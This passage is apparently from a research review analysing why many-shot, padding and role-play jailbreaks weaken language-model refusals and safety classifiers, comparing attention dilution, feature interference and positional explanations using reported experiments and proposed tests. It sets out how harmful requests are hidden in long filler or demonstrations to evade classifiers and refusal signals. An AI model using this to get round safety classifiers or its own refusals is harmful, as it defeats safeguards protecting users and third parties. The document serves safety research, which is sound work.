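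Dilution also depends on how a detector combines evidence from different tokens. Suppose each of 50 harmful tokens scores 10 and every other token scores 0. The average score is 2 in a text of 250 tokens and 0.016 in one of 32,000, but the maximum is 10 in both. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the maximum for this reason in detectors that read the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their earlier designs, trained on short text, had worked poorly on long inputs. A softmax head behaves like a maximum when one token scores far higher than the rest and like an average when all the scores are similar.

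Long context seems to affect chat models much less than these classifiers. In Fu and colleagues' tests, surrounding an openly harmful request with long harmless text barely affected safety on average. A chat model may attend more to a request addressed to it than a classifier does to a passage it has to find. Dilution can hide harmful text from classifiers, but it probably defeats chat models' refusals less often than the classifier results suggest.

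### Many-shot prompts are full of harmful text

Padding attacks resemble LongGuard's neutral filler because everything in the prompt except one request is harmless. A many-shot prompt is closer to the repeated passages because each demonstration adds another harmful question and usually a harmful answer.

Suppose a head looks for signs of harm, and that each harmful token contributes 10 units to its output and each neutral token contributes nothing. If the request receives a share $p$ of the attention, then

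$$\text{output after neutral filler} = 10p, \qquad \text{output after harmful demonstrations} = 10p + 10(1-p) = 10$$

With a 6-point advantage, 32,000 tokens of neutral filler reduce the output from 9.9 to 3.9. With the same length of harmful demonstrations, the output is 10. The request loses attention in both prompts, but only the filler reduces the evidence of harm.

LongGuard also includes a test on 320 many-shot prompts, which averaged about 26,000 words. The table compares the share that each of the six classifiers detected with its results in neutral filler:

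| Classifier | Many-shot prompts | Neutral filler, 256 words | Neutral filler, 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 100% | 88% | 63% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 99.7% | 92% | 74% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 81% | 78% | 14% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 76% | 64% | 22% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 75% | 66% | 16% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 11% | 83% | 50% |

Five of the six models detected many-shot prompts far more often than they detected a harmful passage in 16,384 words of filler, even though the many-shot prompts were longer on average. The argument about evidence of harm predicts this. YuFeng-XGuard is the exception, but in 88% of cases it gave no valid verdict, safe or unsafe, because the demonstrations hijacked its output. That looks more like in-context learning than dilution.

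Average detection fell from 93.3% in the shortest group of many-shot prompts (4k) to 39.4% in the longest (64k). Qwen3Guard missed none of the 320 prompts and PolyGuard missed only one, so the other four classifiers must have averaged about 9% in the longest group. Length itself or interference from the demonstrations may have made them fail, even though the prompts were full of harmful text. Dilution of some other signal is also possible, because the researchers did not measure attention on these prompts.

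Splitting the many-shot prompts into short segments raised detection to 100% for all six classifiers. This doesn't identify the cause, because splitting removes the filler, the length and most of the demonstrations' influence at the same time. The scoring rule also made detection easier, since one unsafe segment was enough to flag the whole prompt. Splitting safe texts of 32,768 words into segments of 64 to 512 words produced false alarms in 35% to 75% of cases.

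Diluted evidence of harm therefore explains padding attacks well but many-shot jailbreaking poorly. Anyone who explains many-shot attacks by dilution has to identify some other signal that the demonstrations weaken.

### Other signals that demonstrations could dilute

One safety signal that might be diluted is an instruction at the start of the prompt to behave safely, because its length stays fixed while the demonstrations accumulate. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, followed two different opening prompts with the same text and measured how quickly the difference between the model's hidden states faded. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, an opening prompt's share of it shrinks as $1/t$ after $t$ further tokens. In trained models, the difference faded more slowly than this beyond the first layers, roughly as $t^{-0.55}$ to $t^{-0.7}$. At those rates,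 making the text ten times longer would leave 20% to 28% of the difference. In a model early in its training, adding a bias to the attention scores to cancel the dilution stopped the fading.

These were small models and the opening prompts were ordinary sentences, so the result only suggests what might happen to a safety instruction. Dilution also can't explain attacks on prompts without such an instruction, unless the opening tokens of the chat format support refusal by themselves. And it fits poorly with Dai and Patel's finding that the content of the demonstrations mattered, because any text that drew the same attention should dilute the instruction equally.

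The diluted safety signal could also be the final request itself. A chat model has to either answer or refuse that request, and it may treat harmful questions earlier in the conversation as already dealt with. The demonstrations would then draw attention away from the request without prompting refusal as it does. They could draw a lot of attention, because their questions resemble the request in content and layout. If their tokens scored as high as the request's, the request would receive only 0.16% of the attention in a 32,000-token prompt.

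There is some direct evidence that the harmful request loses attention. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) studied many-shot prompts with eight demonstrations on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced some or all of the demonstrations' tokens with a placeholder, reducing the share replaced in steps. As that share fell, the attack succeeded more often and attention to the harmful request dropped. Zhao and colleagues report a similar drop in attention as harmless reasoning grows from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

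The placeholders kept the prompts at about the same length, so the number of tokens cannot explain the fall that Hu and colleagues saw. The demonstrations must have drawn attention through their content. But in-context learning predicts this too, since a model that uses the demonstrations has to attend to them, which leaves less attention for the request. *PANDAS* (2025) reports that attention from each demonstration to earlier ones rises with the number of demonstrations and levels off at around 24. Attacks on Claude 2.0 kept growing stronger well beyond 24 demonstrations, so if its attention behaves similarly, this rise cannot explain the later growth.

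None of these measurements shows that the lost attention causes compliance. Researchers could test this by adapting LongGuard's intervention to a chat model. They would leave the demonstrations in place, boost attention to the final request in selected heads, and check whether refusals return. Boosting attention in randomly chosen heads would serve as a control.

Researchers could also replace the assistant's harmful answers in the demonstrations with refusals of the same length. The harmful questions would still compete with the final request for attention. If this competition causes the jailbreak, the model should still become more likely to comply, whereas if the model is learning from the assistant's behaviour, it should refuse more firmly. Researchers would need to measure attention to the request in both versions, because refusals might draw less attention than harmful answers.

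## Whether the refusal signal itself weakens

A model could pay less attention to a harmful request and still refuse it, if the remaining attention were enough to trigger the refusal. A more direct test is to measure whether the refusal component falls as the context grows. Zhao and colleagues did this, but with long stretches of harmless reasoning rather than many-shot prompts.

### The refusal component over 47,000 tokens

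The main measurements come from Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. Every prompt contained the same puzzle followed by a request that was harmless, harmful, or harmful and set inside a simple role-play jailbreak. The model wrote up to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the puzzle, and the researchers cut tokens from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with about 1,000 tokens. They then measured the refusal component at the last token of each version.

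The component stayed near zero in the early layers and became pronounced only after about layer 15. It fell as the reasoning grew longer for both kinds of harmful request, most strongly in the late layers, but barely changed for harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker version of the same pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

Cutting from the middle leaves the text just before the measurement unchanged, so a different final sentence can't explain the fall. The harmless requests are also a useful control. If long reasoning pushed every activation away from refusal, their component should have fallen too. It could have fallen, since it is already negative in the final layers without any reasoning.

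In the prompts Zhao and colleagues tested, the request comes before the reasoning. Tokens can't attend to later text, so for a given prompt the activations at the request's own tokens are identical at 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. Longer reasoning therefore can't weaken the model's representation of the request, but it can change how much later tokens take from it. In a many-shot prompt, the demonstrations come before the request, where they can alter how the model represents it, and the reply follows the request almost immediately. The fall that Zhao and colleagues measured may therefore not occur in many-shot jailbreaking.

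The choice of token is also questionable. The study measures the component at the last token of the puzzle reasoning, before the model turns to the request. The model isn't yet deciding whether to refuse, so a low component at that point may not predict what it does later. The study also compares the component between successful and failed attacks, but at the last token of the finished reply. By then the model has already refused or complied, and that outcome could have caused the difference.

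### Does longer reasoning mean fewer refusals?

In a pilot experiment on 100 harmful requests, the reasoning model s1-32B complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The three conditions differ in content as well as length. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the content of the reasoning influences whether a model refuses, and that different reasoning from the same prompt can lead to opposite outcomes. A longer chain of thought gives the model more opportunities to produce reasoning that leads it to answer, which would raise compliance even if the refusal signal were not diluted.

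On GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, the attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The test used only 50 requests, so each figure has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points, and the differences give no evidence of a trend in either direction. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting may not control the length of the visible reasoning. Still, if minimal effort did produce little reasoning, something other than reasoning caused most of the attack's success on this model.

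### What the attention heads show

To explain the falling component, Zhao and colleagues looked at attention from the last token of the response to two parts of the prompt. They divided the attention on the harmful request, $H$, by the attention on the puzzle, $P$:

$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\sum_{t \in H} \alpha_t}{\sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t}$$

The ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. It was not reported for longer reasoning, although the refusal component was measured over a much wider range.

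The ratio also doesn't measure attention dilution as such, because $H$ and $P$ are both fixed parts of the prompt and added reasoning takes attention from both. Suppose the request gets 1.9% of the attention and the puzzle 10%. If longer reasoning halves both shares, the request has lost half its attention, but the ratio is still 0.19. A falling ratio means that the model's attention has shifted from the request towards the puzzle, as one would expect when the model is working on the puzzle.

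The shift was clearest in layers 15 to 35, and the researchers selected the 60 heads there whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. Disabling six of these heads lowered the refusal component more than disabling six random ones. Among the selected heads, disabling those in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than disabling those in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that long reasoning undermines a specific network of safety-critical heads. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these heads help produce the refusal signal. It does not establish that length weakens refusal by acting on them. Switching a head off is a far more drastic change than modestly shifting its attention, so the result is a poor guide to what such a shift would do.

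The random heads are also a weak comparison because heads chosen for how they attend to the harmful request are more likely than random ones to carry information about it. A better control would use heads that attend to the request just as much but whose attention to it stays constant as the reasoning grows longer.

Disabling the selected heads would test whether length acts through them. If it does, the component should then stop falling as the prompt gets longer. If the component keeps falling at the same rate, most of the effect must come through some other route.

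### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful even when its refusal signal is weak. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured the two separately. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. They did this at the request tokens and again at the tokens that open the assistant's reply. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong inside a role-play prompt as without one.

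In three open models, when the role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the score in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when reading them, but most of that distinction was missing when they began to answer.

When the models still refused a request, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30, so the signal had lost about 70% of its strength. A large fall in a refusal measurement can therefore leave behaviour unchanged. To link a weaker signal to compliance, researchers have to find the level at which the model stops refusing, and Zhao and colleagues did not find that level for their long prompts.

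The same pattern appears in attacks that don't depend on length. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak prompts in general make last-token activations much less similar to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had already found this with an optimised suffix.

The harmfulness signal can return even after the model has started to comply. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. For two of the three attacks they studied, the harmfulness and refusal signals in this average were both about as strong as in ordinary harmful replies. They think the signals return too late to change the course of the reply. For the third attack, which hides the request in code, both signals were weaker.

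They also found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separate in the late layers, so a projection from the middle of the network could mix the two. Zhao and colleagues saw the largest fall in the late layers of Qwen3-14B. If that model has a similar structure, the fall is more likely to be in refusal than in recognition of harm.

### Where the refusal signal is strongest

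Most of these measurements are taken at the last token of the prompt or of the reasoning. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is the right place to measure. They used 40 pairs of short prompts that differed in one key term, such as asking how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless request.

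Activations at the harmful word could trigger a refusal from the early layers onwards. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, at the tokens immediately after that word, such as the question mark. It weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. At positions further from the harmful word, the effect moved into deeper layers.

The prompts were short, so the distances were only a few tokens. The method also somewhat favours early positions, because an activation copied into an early token can influence every token after it. But Hu, Wang and colleagues report that the earlier pattern often survives attacks that suppress the signal at the end of the prompt, including optimised suffixes. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations the model has already computed for the request.

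A low last-token reading may therefore mean that the model never detected the harm, that it detected the harm but didn't pass the information on, or that a later step suppressed the refusal. To help separate these explanations, researchers could measure the signal in a many-shot prompt just after the harmful word in the final request and again at the start of the reply. If only the second reading is weak, the model failed to pass the signal on, but if both are weak, the demonstrations changed how the model represents the request. The drift that Chen and colleagues observed under harmful demonstrations fits either case because they measured it only at the last token.

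### Gradual dilution or sudden suppression

Dilution should weaken the refusal signal gradually as text accumulates. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that the signal dropped suddenly in several reasoning models with weak safety training. They trained a simple classifier to predict from an activation whether the model would refuse, then applied it at every token of the model's reasoning about harmful requests. The predicted chance of refusal rose, levelled off at about the height seen in well-trained models, then collapsed over the last few tokens before the reply, which are part of the fixed text that marks the end of the reasoning.

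The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that work against refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Since the reasoning was just as long as before, the information needed for a refusal must still have been available. Something in these models was therefore suppressing the refusal signal, and the length of the reasoning had not weakened it.

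The classifier may have learned to detect harmful topics rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal replies came from ordinary conversations. If so, the high plateau shows that the model recognises the harm, and the drop shows where that recognition fails to lead to refusal. Either interpretation is closer to the role-play results than to gradual dilution.

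Neither study refutes the other. Yin and colleagues studied reasoning about the harmful request, while Zhao and colleagues studied reasoning about an unrelated puzzle and stopped measuring before the model finished reasoning, so they could not have seen a drop at the end. Qwen3-Thinking, from the same family as the model Zhao and colleagues used, showed little or no sudden drop. Length could still play some part in models that show a sudden drop, since the drop shrank and refusals became more common when Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short.

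### Restoring the signal at long length

Zhao and colleagues added and removed the refusal direction only in ordinary prompts. They did not restore the component along that direction in a long prompt, so its decline there could be a side effect of whatever makes the model comply.

The test needs a carefully chosen dose, because enough of the refusal direction will make a model refuse almost anything. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the component falls between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens at a given layer and position. Researchers could make two changes:

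$$x'_{47\text{k}} = x_{47\text{k}} + \Delta\,\hat{r}, \qquad x'_{1\text{k}} = x_{1\text{k}} - \Delta\,\hat{r}$$

The first test adds to the long prompt exactly the amount of refusal signal that is missing. If refusal dilution is the cause, the model should then refuse about as often as it does after 1,000 tokens. The second test subtracts the same amount from the short prompt, and the model should then comply about as often as it does with the long one. The second test is more demanding because a general tendency to refuse cannot produce the predicted result. Shifts of the same size along random directions would serve as a control.

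On short prompts, partial changes to the refusal signal do affect how often models refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) added and subtracted different amounts of the refusal direction in eight models. The models refused more often as more of the direction was added and less often as more was subtracted, while random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most 0.02. A moderate fall in the refusal component could therefore make refusals moderately less common. But when inserted words made a model more likely to refuse, subtracting the direction undid only 41% to 92% of the increase, depending on the model.

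Chowdhury and colleagues tried a similar repair on role-play jailbreaks. They added back the missing part of the harmful–harmless difference at the start of the reply, and in the best settings the models refused every request that had succeeded under role-play. They chose those settings on the same requests they used to measure the effect, so the 100% figure is optimistic. Related edits, which reversed the effect of the scenario text, also made models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 in Gemma 2 9B. A test of the repair on long prompts would therefore need to report refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

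For many-shot jailbreaking, the natural control is again plain prose of the same length. If the refusal signal weakens as much after the prose as after the many-shot prompt, but the model still refuses after the prose, the weakening isn't enough to explain the attack.

### How much noise other features could add

The interference explanation depends on how much noise other active features add to the refusal signal. No published estimate seems to exist, so the figures below come from an original calculation based on simple assumptions.

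Suppose the refusal feature has a strength of 1, and $k$ other features, also of strength 1, point in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. Each one's overlap with the refusal direction is zero on average and has a variance of $1/d$. The variances add, so the typical size of the total noise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a figure that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. With 100 other features active, the noise is about 0.16, or a sixth of the refusal signal. If the model refuses whenever the reading is above 0.5, the chances of a failed refusal are:

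| Other active features | Typical noise | Chance that the reading falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 31% |

Random noise raises the reading as often as it lowers it, so the chance of failure stays below 50% however many features are active. Claude 2.0 complied with 73% of deception requests after 205 demonstrations, more than random interference can explain under these assumptions. The noise should also make the model refuse some harmless requests. Their refusal feature has a strength of 0, and noise lifts the reading above 0.5 with the same probability as in the table. A model that answered 16% of harmful requests because of interference should therefore refuse 16% of harmless ones.

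It is also unclear why a longer context would activate more features at the position where the model decides. A head outputs a weighted average of what it attends to, not a sum. Suppose it spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, each with a different feature of strength 1. Each feature then reaches the output with a strength of $1/n$, and the noise is

$$\sqrt{n \cdot \frac{1}{n^2} \cdot \frac{1}{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nd}}$$

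That is 0.0016 for 100 tokens and 0.00016 for 10,000, so the noise shrinks as the text grows. Averaging also shrinks the contribution of a fixed request, which is dilution. Interference could still grow with length if a long context led later layers to activate more features at that position, but a long context doesn't necessarily do this.

Averaging preserves whatever the tokens have in common. If every demonstration carries a feature for "the assistant complies" and that feature points against refusal, it reaches the output at nearly full strength. But such a feature represents what the model learns from the demonstrations, so this is in-context learning, not a separate mechanism.

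Assuming random directions may underestimate the interference. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) describes interference in language models as uneven, with much of the risk concentrated in a few neurons that encode many features. The overlaps might also have the same sign. A typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, so 64 features that all point slightly against refusal would cancel the signal completely. The optimised inputs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* exploit such overlaps, but people who write demonstrations of an assistant complying do not choose them for this effect.

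The measurements on Qwen3-14B also fit poorly with a consistent push against refusal. Every prompt contained the same puzzle, so the reasoning should have activated much the same features whatever the request was. Interference from those features would add the same amount to every reading, so it should have lowered the refusal component for harmless requests too, but the component fell only for harmful ones. A shrinking contribution from the request explains this better, so on this point the evidence favours dilution over interference.

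Direct evidence for interference comes from other kinds of network. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that successful attacks closely matched the attacks they had predicted from overlaps between features. Shi and colleagues note that in one of these tests, the attacks stopped working altogether once the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes separate. Experiments on image classifiers gave weaker support. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though networks can be vulnerable without it.

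One result on language models is compatible with interference. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared which jailbreak prompts worked on different small models. The results correlated at 0.984 between models built on the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between separate runs on the same data. Accidental overlaps between features could vary from run to run and explain this gap, but so could many other things. The study did not measure superposition, and it left out prompts that were too long for the models' context window.

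No published study appears to link many-shot jailbreaking's success to superposition. Researchers could test for a link with existing methods by measuring the refusal component over many different prompts at each length. Random interference should make the measurements vary more as prompts get longer without changing their average, for both harmful and harmless requests. If dilution is the cause, the average should fall, but only for harmful requests.

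## Positions beyond those covered by safety training

A harmful request in a long prompt may sit at a position, or at a distance from the reply, that safety training never covered. According to the positional-shift explanation, this mismatch causes refusals to fail. How plausible this is depends partly on how models encode position.

### Rotary position encoding

Attention compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which by itself ignores where the two tokens are. Many open models, including the Llama family, add this information with rotary position encoding. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It then turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position $t$:

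$$R(t\omega) = \begin{bmatrix} \cos t\omega & -\sin t\omega \\ \sin t\omega & \cos t\omega \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $\omega$ is the pair's turning rate, which differs from pair to pair. For a query $q$ at position $i$ and a key $k$ at position $j$, the pair contributes

$$\left(R(i\omega)\,q\right) \cdot \left(R(j\omega)\,k\right) = q^{\top} R\big((j-i)\,\omega\big)\, k$$

to the attention score. The two separate positions have dropped out, and only the distance between them remains. If both arrows have length one and pointed the same way before turning, the contribution is $\cos\big((i-j)\,\omega\big)$.

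A pair that turns by one radian per token completes a circle about every six tokens, so even short texts cover all its angles. A slow pair might turn by only 0.0001 radians per token. In texts of up to 4,000 tokens, its angle never exceeds 23 degrees and its contribution stays between 0.92 and 1. At a distance of 32,000 tokens, the angle is 183 degrees and the contribution is close to −1. A model trained only on the shorter texts could not have learned how to handle that value.

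### Extending the context window

Developers often pretrain a model on fairly short texts and extend its context window afterwards. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) describes doing this by dividing every position by a constant. Stretching a window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens requires a constant of 16, so token 32,000 gets the angles that token 2,000 had before. All the angles then stay within the range that pretraining covered. However, neighbouring tokens are now only a sixteenth of a step apart, so the model needs brief fine-tuning to adjust.

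*YaRN* (2023) extended Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens with a more refined method. According to the survey *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), YaRN requires fine-tuning on less than 0.1% of the original pretraining data. Models fine-tuned on 64,000-token texts kept getting better at predicting text as the context grew to 128,000 tokens.

Completely unfamiliar angles are therefore unlikely to cause failures in a model used within its extended window. The explanation has to be narrowed to the claim that extension teaches the model to handle ordinary text at long distances but not to refuse there.

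Rotary encoding also limits how a late position could matter. Adding the same number to every position doesn't change the distances between tokens, so it doesn't change the attention scores. An adjacent request and reply have the same angles between them after 70,000 tokens as at the start of a prompt. A late position can matter only through the distance to earlier tokens, such as the system instructions, or through the text in between.

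### What safety training covers

Shah and colleagues suggest that in typical safety data the refusal immediately follows the request. A broader version of the explanation adds that most of these examples are short, so training covers refusals only near the start of the model's context window.

Outsiders can rarely check either assumption, because developers publish few details of their safety data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's defence against many-shot attacks but does not give the length of the training examples. Examples in public safety datasets, however, tend to be short. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this of two common datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and addresses the lack of long examples with a new dataset whose examples average 40,900 tokens.

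### Harmless padding and the position of the request

Shah and colleagues provide the main evidence for an effect of position. They placed 80 harmful requests from HarmBench at the start of long, harmless texts on related topics. They also tried a many-shot attack on the same models. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | With many-shot attack |
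|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 54.5 | 12.5 |

Harmless text more than doubled the success rate on Llama but made little difference on Gemini, where about five more requests succeeded. The many-shot attack was most effective on Gemini and lowered the success rate on Mistral. If unfamiliar positions caused both kinds of failure, models vulnerable to one attack should usually be vulnerable to the other. These results show no sign of a shared cause, though the comparison is rough because the prompts may have differed in length.

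On Llama, both the success rate and the share of replies without a refusal fell steadily as the request moved from the start to the end of a 20,000-token prompt. A browser agent based on GPT-4o was also more likely to carry out a harmful task when the task came first.

This result fits the distance-based version of the explanation and counts against the absolute-position version, which predicts more compliance when the request comes late. But the wording around the request also changed slightly with its position, and refusal dilution could produce the same difference. If harmless text after a request gradually lowers the refusal component, a request at the start would lose more of it because far more text follows.

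Several of the other findings need a different explanation:

- **The topic of the text.** Related text weakened Llama's refusals far more than web-page code of the same length. The request was equally far from the reply in both cases, so distance cannot account for the gap. The two kinds of text differed in format as well as topic, so the topic may not account for all of it either.
- **Qwen's response to the middle.** Qwen refused least when the request was between a quarter and halfway through the text, although a request at the start was further from the reply. Harmful replies were also least common there. Shah and colleagues suspect that the model often overlooked the request.
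- **Mistral's lower success rate.** Mistral refused less as the text grew, as the explanation predicts, but it also became worse at carrying out the requests. Its success rate therefore understates the loss of refusals.

The distance between request and reply also doesn't have to be large to matter. In an analysis of attacks with a fixed computing budget, Shah and colleagues found that about 1,000 tokens of harmless text, well within the length of an ordinary conversation, already gave the attacker an advantage. If safety training failed to cover this case, it must have missed the distance between request and reply, not the length of the prompt.

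### Distant requests that models still reject

Distance between a harmful request and the reply does not by itself make most recent models much less safe. Fu and colleagues inserted openly harmful requests at random points in long, harmless contexts from unrelated books and found little loss of safety. In the 64,000-token prompts, a typical request was tens of thousands of tokens from the reply.

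This result may overstate how well refusal carries over. The researchers counted every reply as safe unless it fully carried out the request, so replies from a model that missed the request also counted as safe. When they replaced the harmful request with a harmless one, GPT-OSS-20B recovered it only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. Some of the 99% of its responses that were counted as safe may therefore have come from failing to find the request.

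Reasoning models offer another test, because their reasoning comes between the request and the reply. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens, and all three still refused more than 99% of plain harmful requests. Refusals usually became less common when the researchers combined reasoning with an existing jailbreak. They attribute this to attention dilution, and say rotary encoding makes it worse because it tends to weaken attention to distant tokens.

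Their proposed remedy repeats the whole input after the reasoning, so that a copy of the request is close to the reply. These are Qwen3-8B's refusal rates, in percent, under three jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | No reasoning | With reasoning | Input repeated after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 92.3 | 57.4 | 64.6 |
| PAP | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.7 |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4 | 40.0 | 47.1 |

The content of the reasoning probably reduced refusals more than the distance did. If distance had caused most of the loss, repeating the input to bring the request closer should have restored most of the lost refusals in every row. It did so only for ArtPrompt, where the loss was small. With FlipAttack, it restored about a fifth of them. However, the repeated input also contained the jailbreak again, which could have offset some of the benefit.

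### Why many-shot attacks fit poorly

In many-shot jailbreaking, the request comes right before the reply, so distance between them cannot explain why the attack works. Shah and colleagues' results even suggest that this placement should help the model refuse.

The remaining possible cause is distance from the start of the prompt. The likelihood of harmful replies rises along a smooth curve, even in short prompts. If refusals weakened only beyond the range that safety training covered, the attack should instead have no effect up to some length and then begin to work. Anil and colleagues found the smooth curve even for Llama 2 70B, which has a window of 4,096 tokens, and GPT-5.4 became more compliant after only four demonstrations.

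Position also cannot explain why the order of the demonstrations mattered so much in Dai and Patel's tests on Gemma, because reordering them did not move the final request or the reply.

Unfamiliar positions could still make the attack more effective at extreme lengths. Kim and colleagues saw attacks succeed more often again near the end of some models' context windows, even when they filled the prompt with meaningless or repeated text. The classifiers in LongGuard also missed more harmful text in long inputs made up only of copies of that text. However, greater length does not necessarily help the attacker. When Hadeliya and colleagues padded agents' prompts, some models refused more often and others less often.

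### Suffixes that depend on their location

Attacks, like defences, can depend on position. Anil and colleagues combined many-shot jailbreaking with an optimised suffix, which they added to each question in the prompt. The suffix lost most of its effect when many demonstrations came first, and they suspect this is because it works only at a particular location and each added demonstration pushes it further back.

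In models that use rotary encoding, a pure location effect is less likely. The last suffix stays next to the final request and the reply, so the angles between them do not change. The distance to the start of the prompt does change and, more importantly, so does the text in between. A suffix optimised for one exact context may fail in another for reasons that have little to do with position. The demonstrations had also already made the harmful reply more likely, so the suffix had less to add.

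A suffix optimised with the demonstrations already in place should keep more of its effect under either account. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to change the suffix's distance from the start of the prompt without changing the text. *SlotGCG* (2026) tests a related question in short prompts, whether optimised tokens work better at some points in a request than at others.

This kind of position dependence makes the suffix less effective in a long prompt, so it cannot explain why many-shot attacks work better in long prompts.

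### Long-context safety benchmarks

Two projects called *LongSafety* have measured model safety on long documents. In one, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with related documents averaging 5,424 words. They tested 16 models from 2024 or earlier, and every one gave fewer safe responses with the document than without it.

The scoring exaggerates the drop. With a document, a model had to respond safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. Without a document, it had to respond safely only once. If a model is safe 80% of the time and its two responses are independent, it passes the double test only 64% of the time. The third column below applies this calculation to four of the models, and all figures are percentages:

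| Model | Safe without document | Expected from double scoring alone | Safe with document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.6 | 58.7 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 13.4 |

Double scoring could account for most of the drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku but less than a third of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B. A model's two responses to the same instruction are probably similar, so the actual effect of double scoring is smaller than the table suggests. The combined score also doesn't show whether the instruction's position mattered.

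Lu and colleagues shortened the documents to separate length from content, keeping the passages most relevant to the risk. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents grew, even though each added passage was less relevant than the ones before it. This is good evidence that length itself matters for those models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed. Since 500 words is a familiar length, position is a poor explanation for their decline.

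In a separate test at matched lengths, all four models were least safe with a related document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. Shah and colleagues also found that related text reduced safety the most. A related document may contain harmful material that the model only has to summarise or rewrite, which is a different task from refusing a request on its own.

The other project, by Huang and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether the safety training examples were simply too short. They fine-tuned models on long documents paired with questions and safe answers. They also made a short version of the dataset, with the same questions and answers but no documents. Both versions included general training on long texts. If the models failed only because their safety training lacked long prompts, the short version should hardly help.

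The short version provided more than 60% of the improvement. On multiple-choice questions in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score rose from 43.2% to 50.4% with the short version and 54.5% with the long one. Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 51.4% to 59.1% and 63.7%. The two ordinary safety datasets, mixed with the same general training data, changed the scores by at most about three points. The models had mostly needed examples of the right kinds of task, whatever their length. A lack of long safety examples could explain only the remaining four or five points.

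The improvement also seemed to extend beyond the training length. In a related experiment without the general long-text training, the researchers trained on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. Qwen gained about 15 points at every limit, whereas Llama's gain shrank from 7.4 points at 32,000 to 3.4 and then 1.4. Llama's safety behavior seems to weaken on prompts longer than those it was trained on. But the test prompts averaged only 41,900 tokens, so most were probably much shorter than the highest limit. The test was also multiple-choice, and picking out a safe answer is easier for a model than refusing in its own words.

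### Changing positions without adding text

A direct test of the explanation would change the position numbers in a prompt but not its text. This would add no tokens that could dilute attention or that the model could learn from in context.

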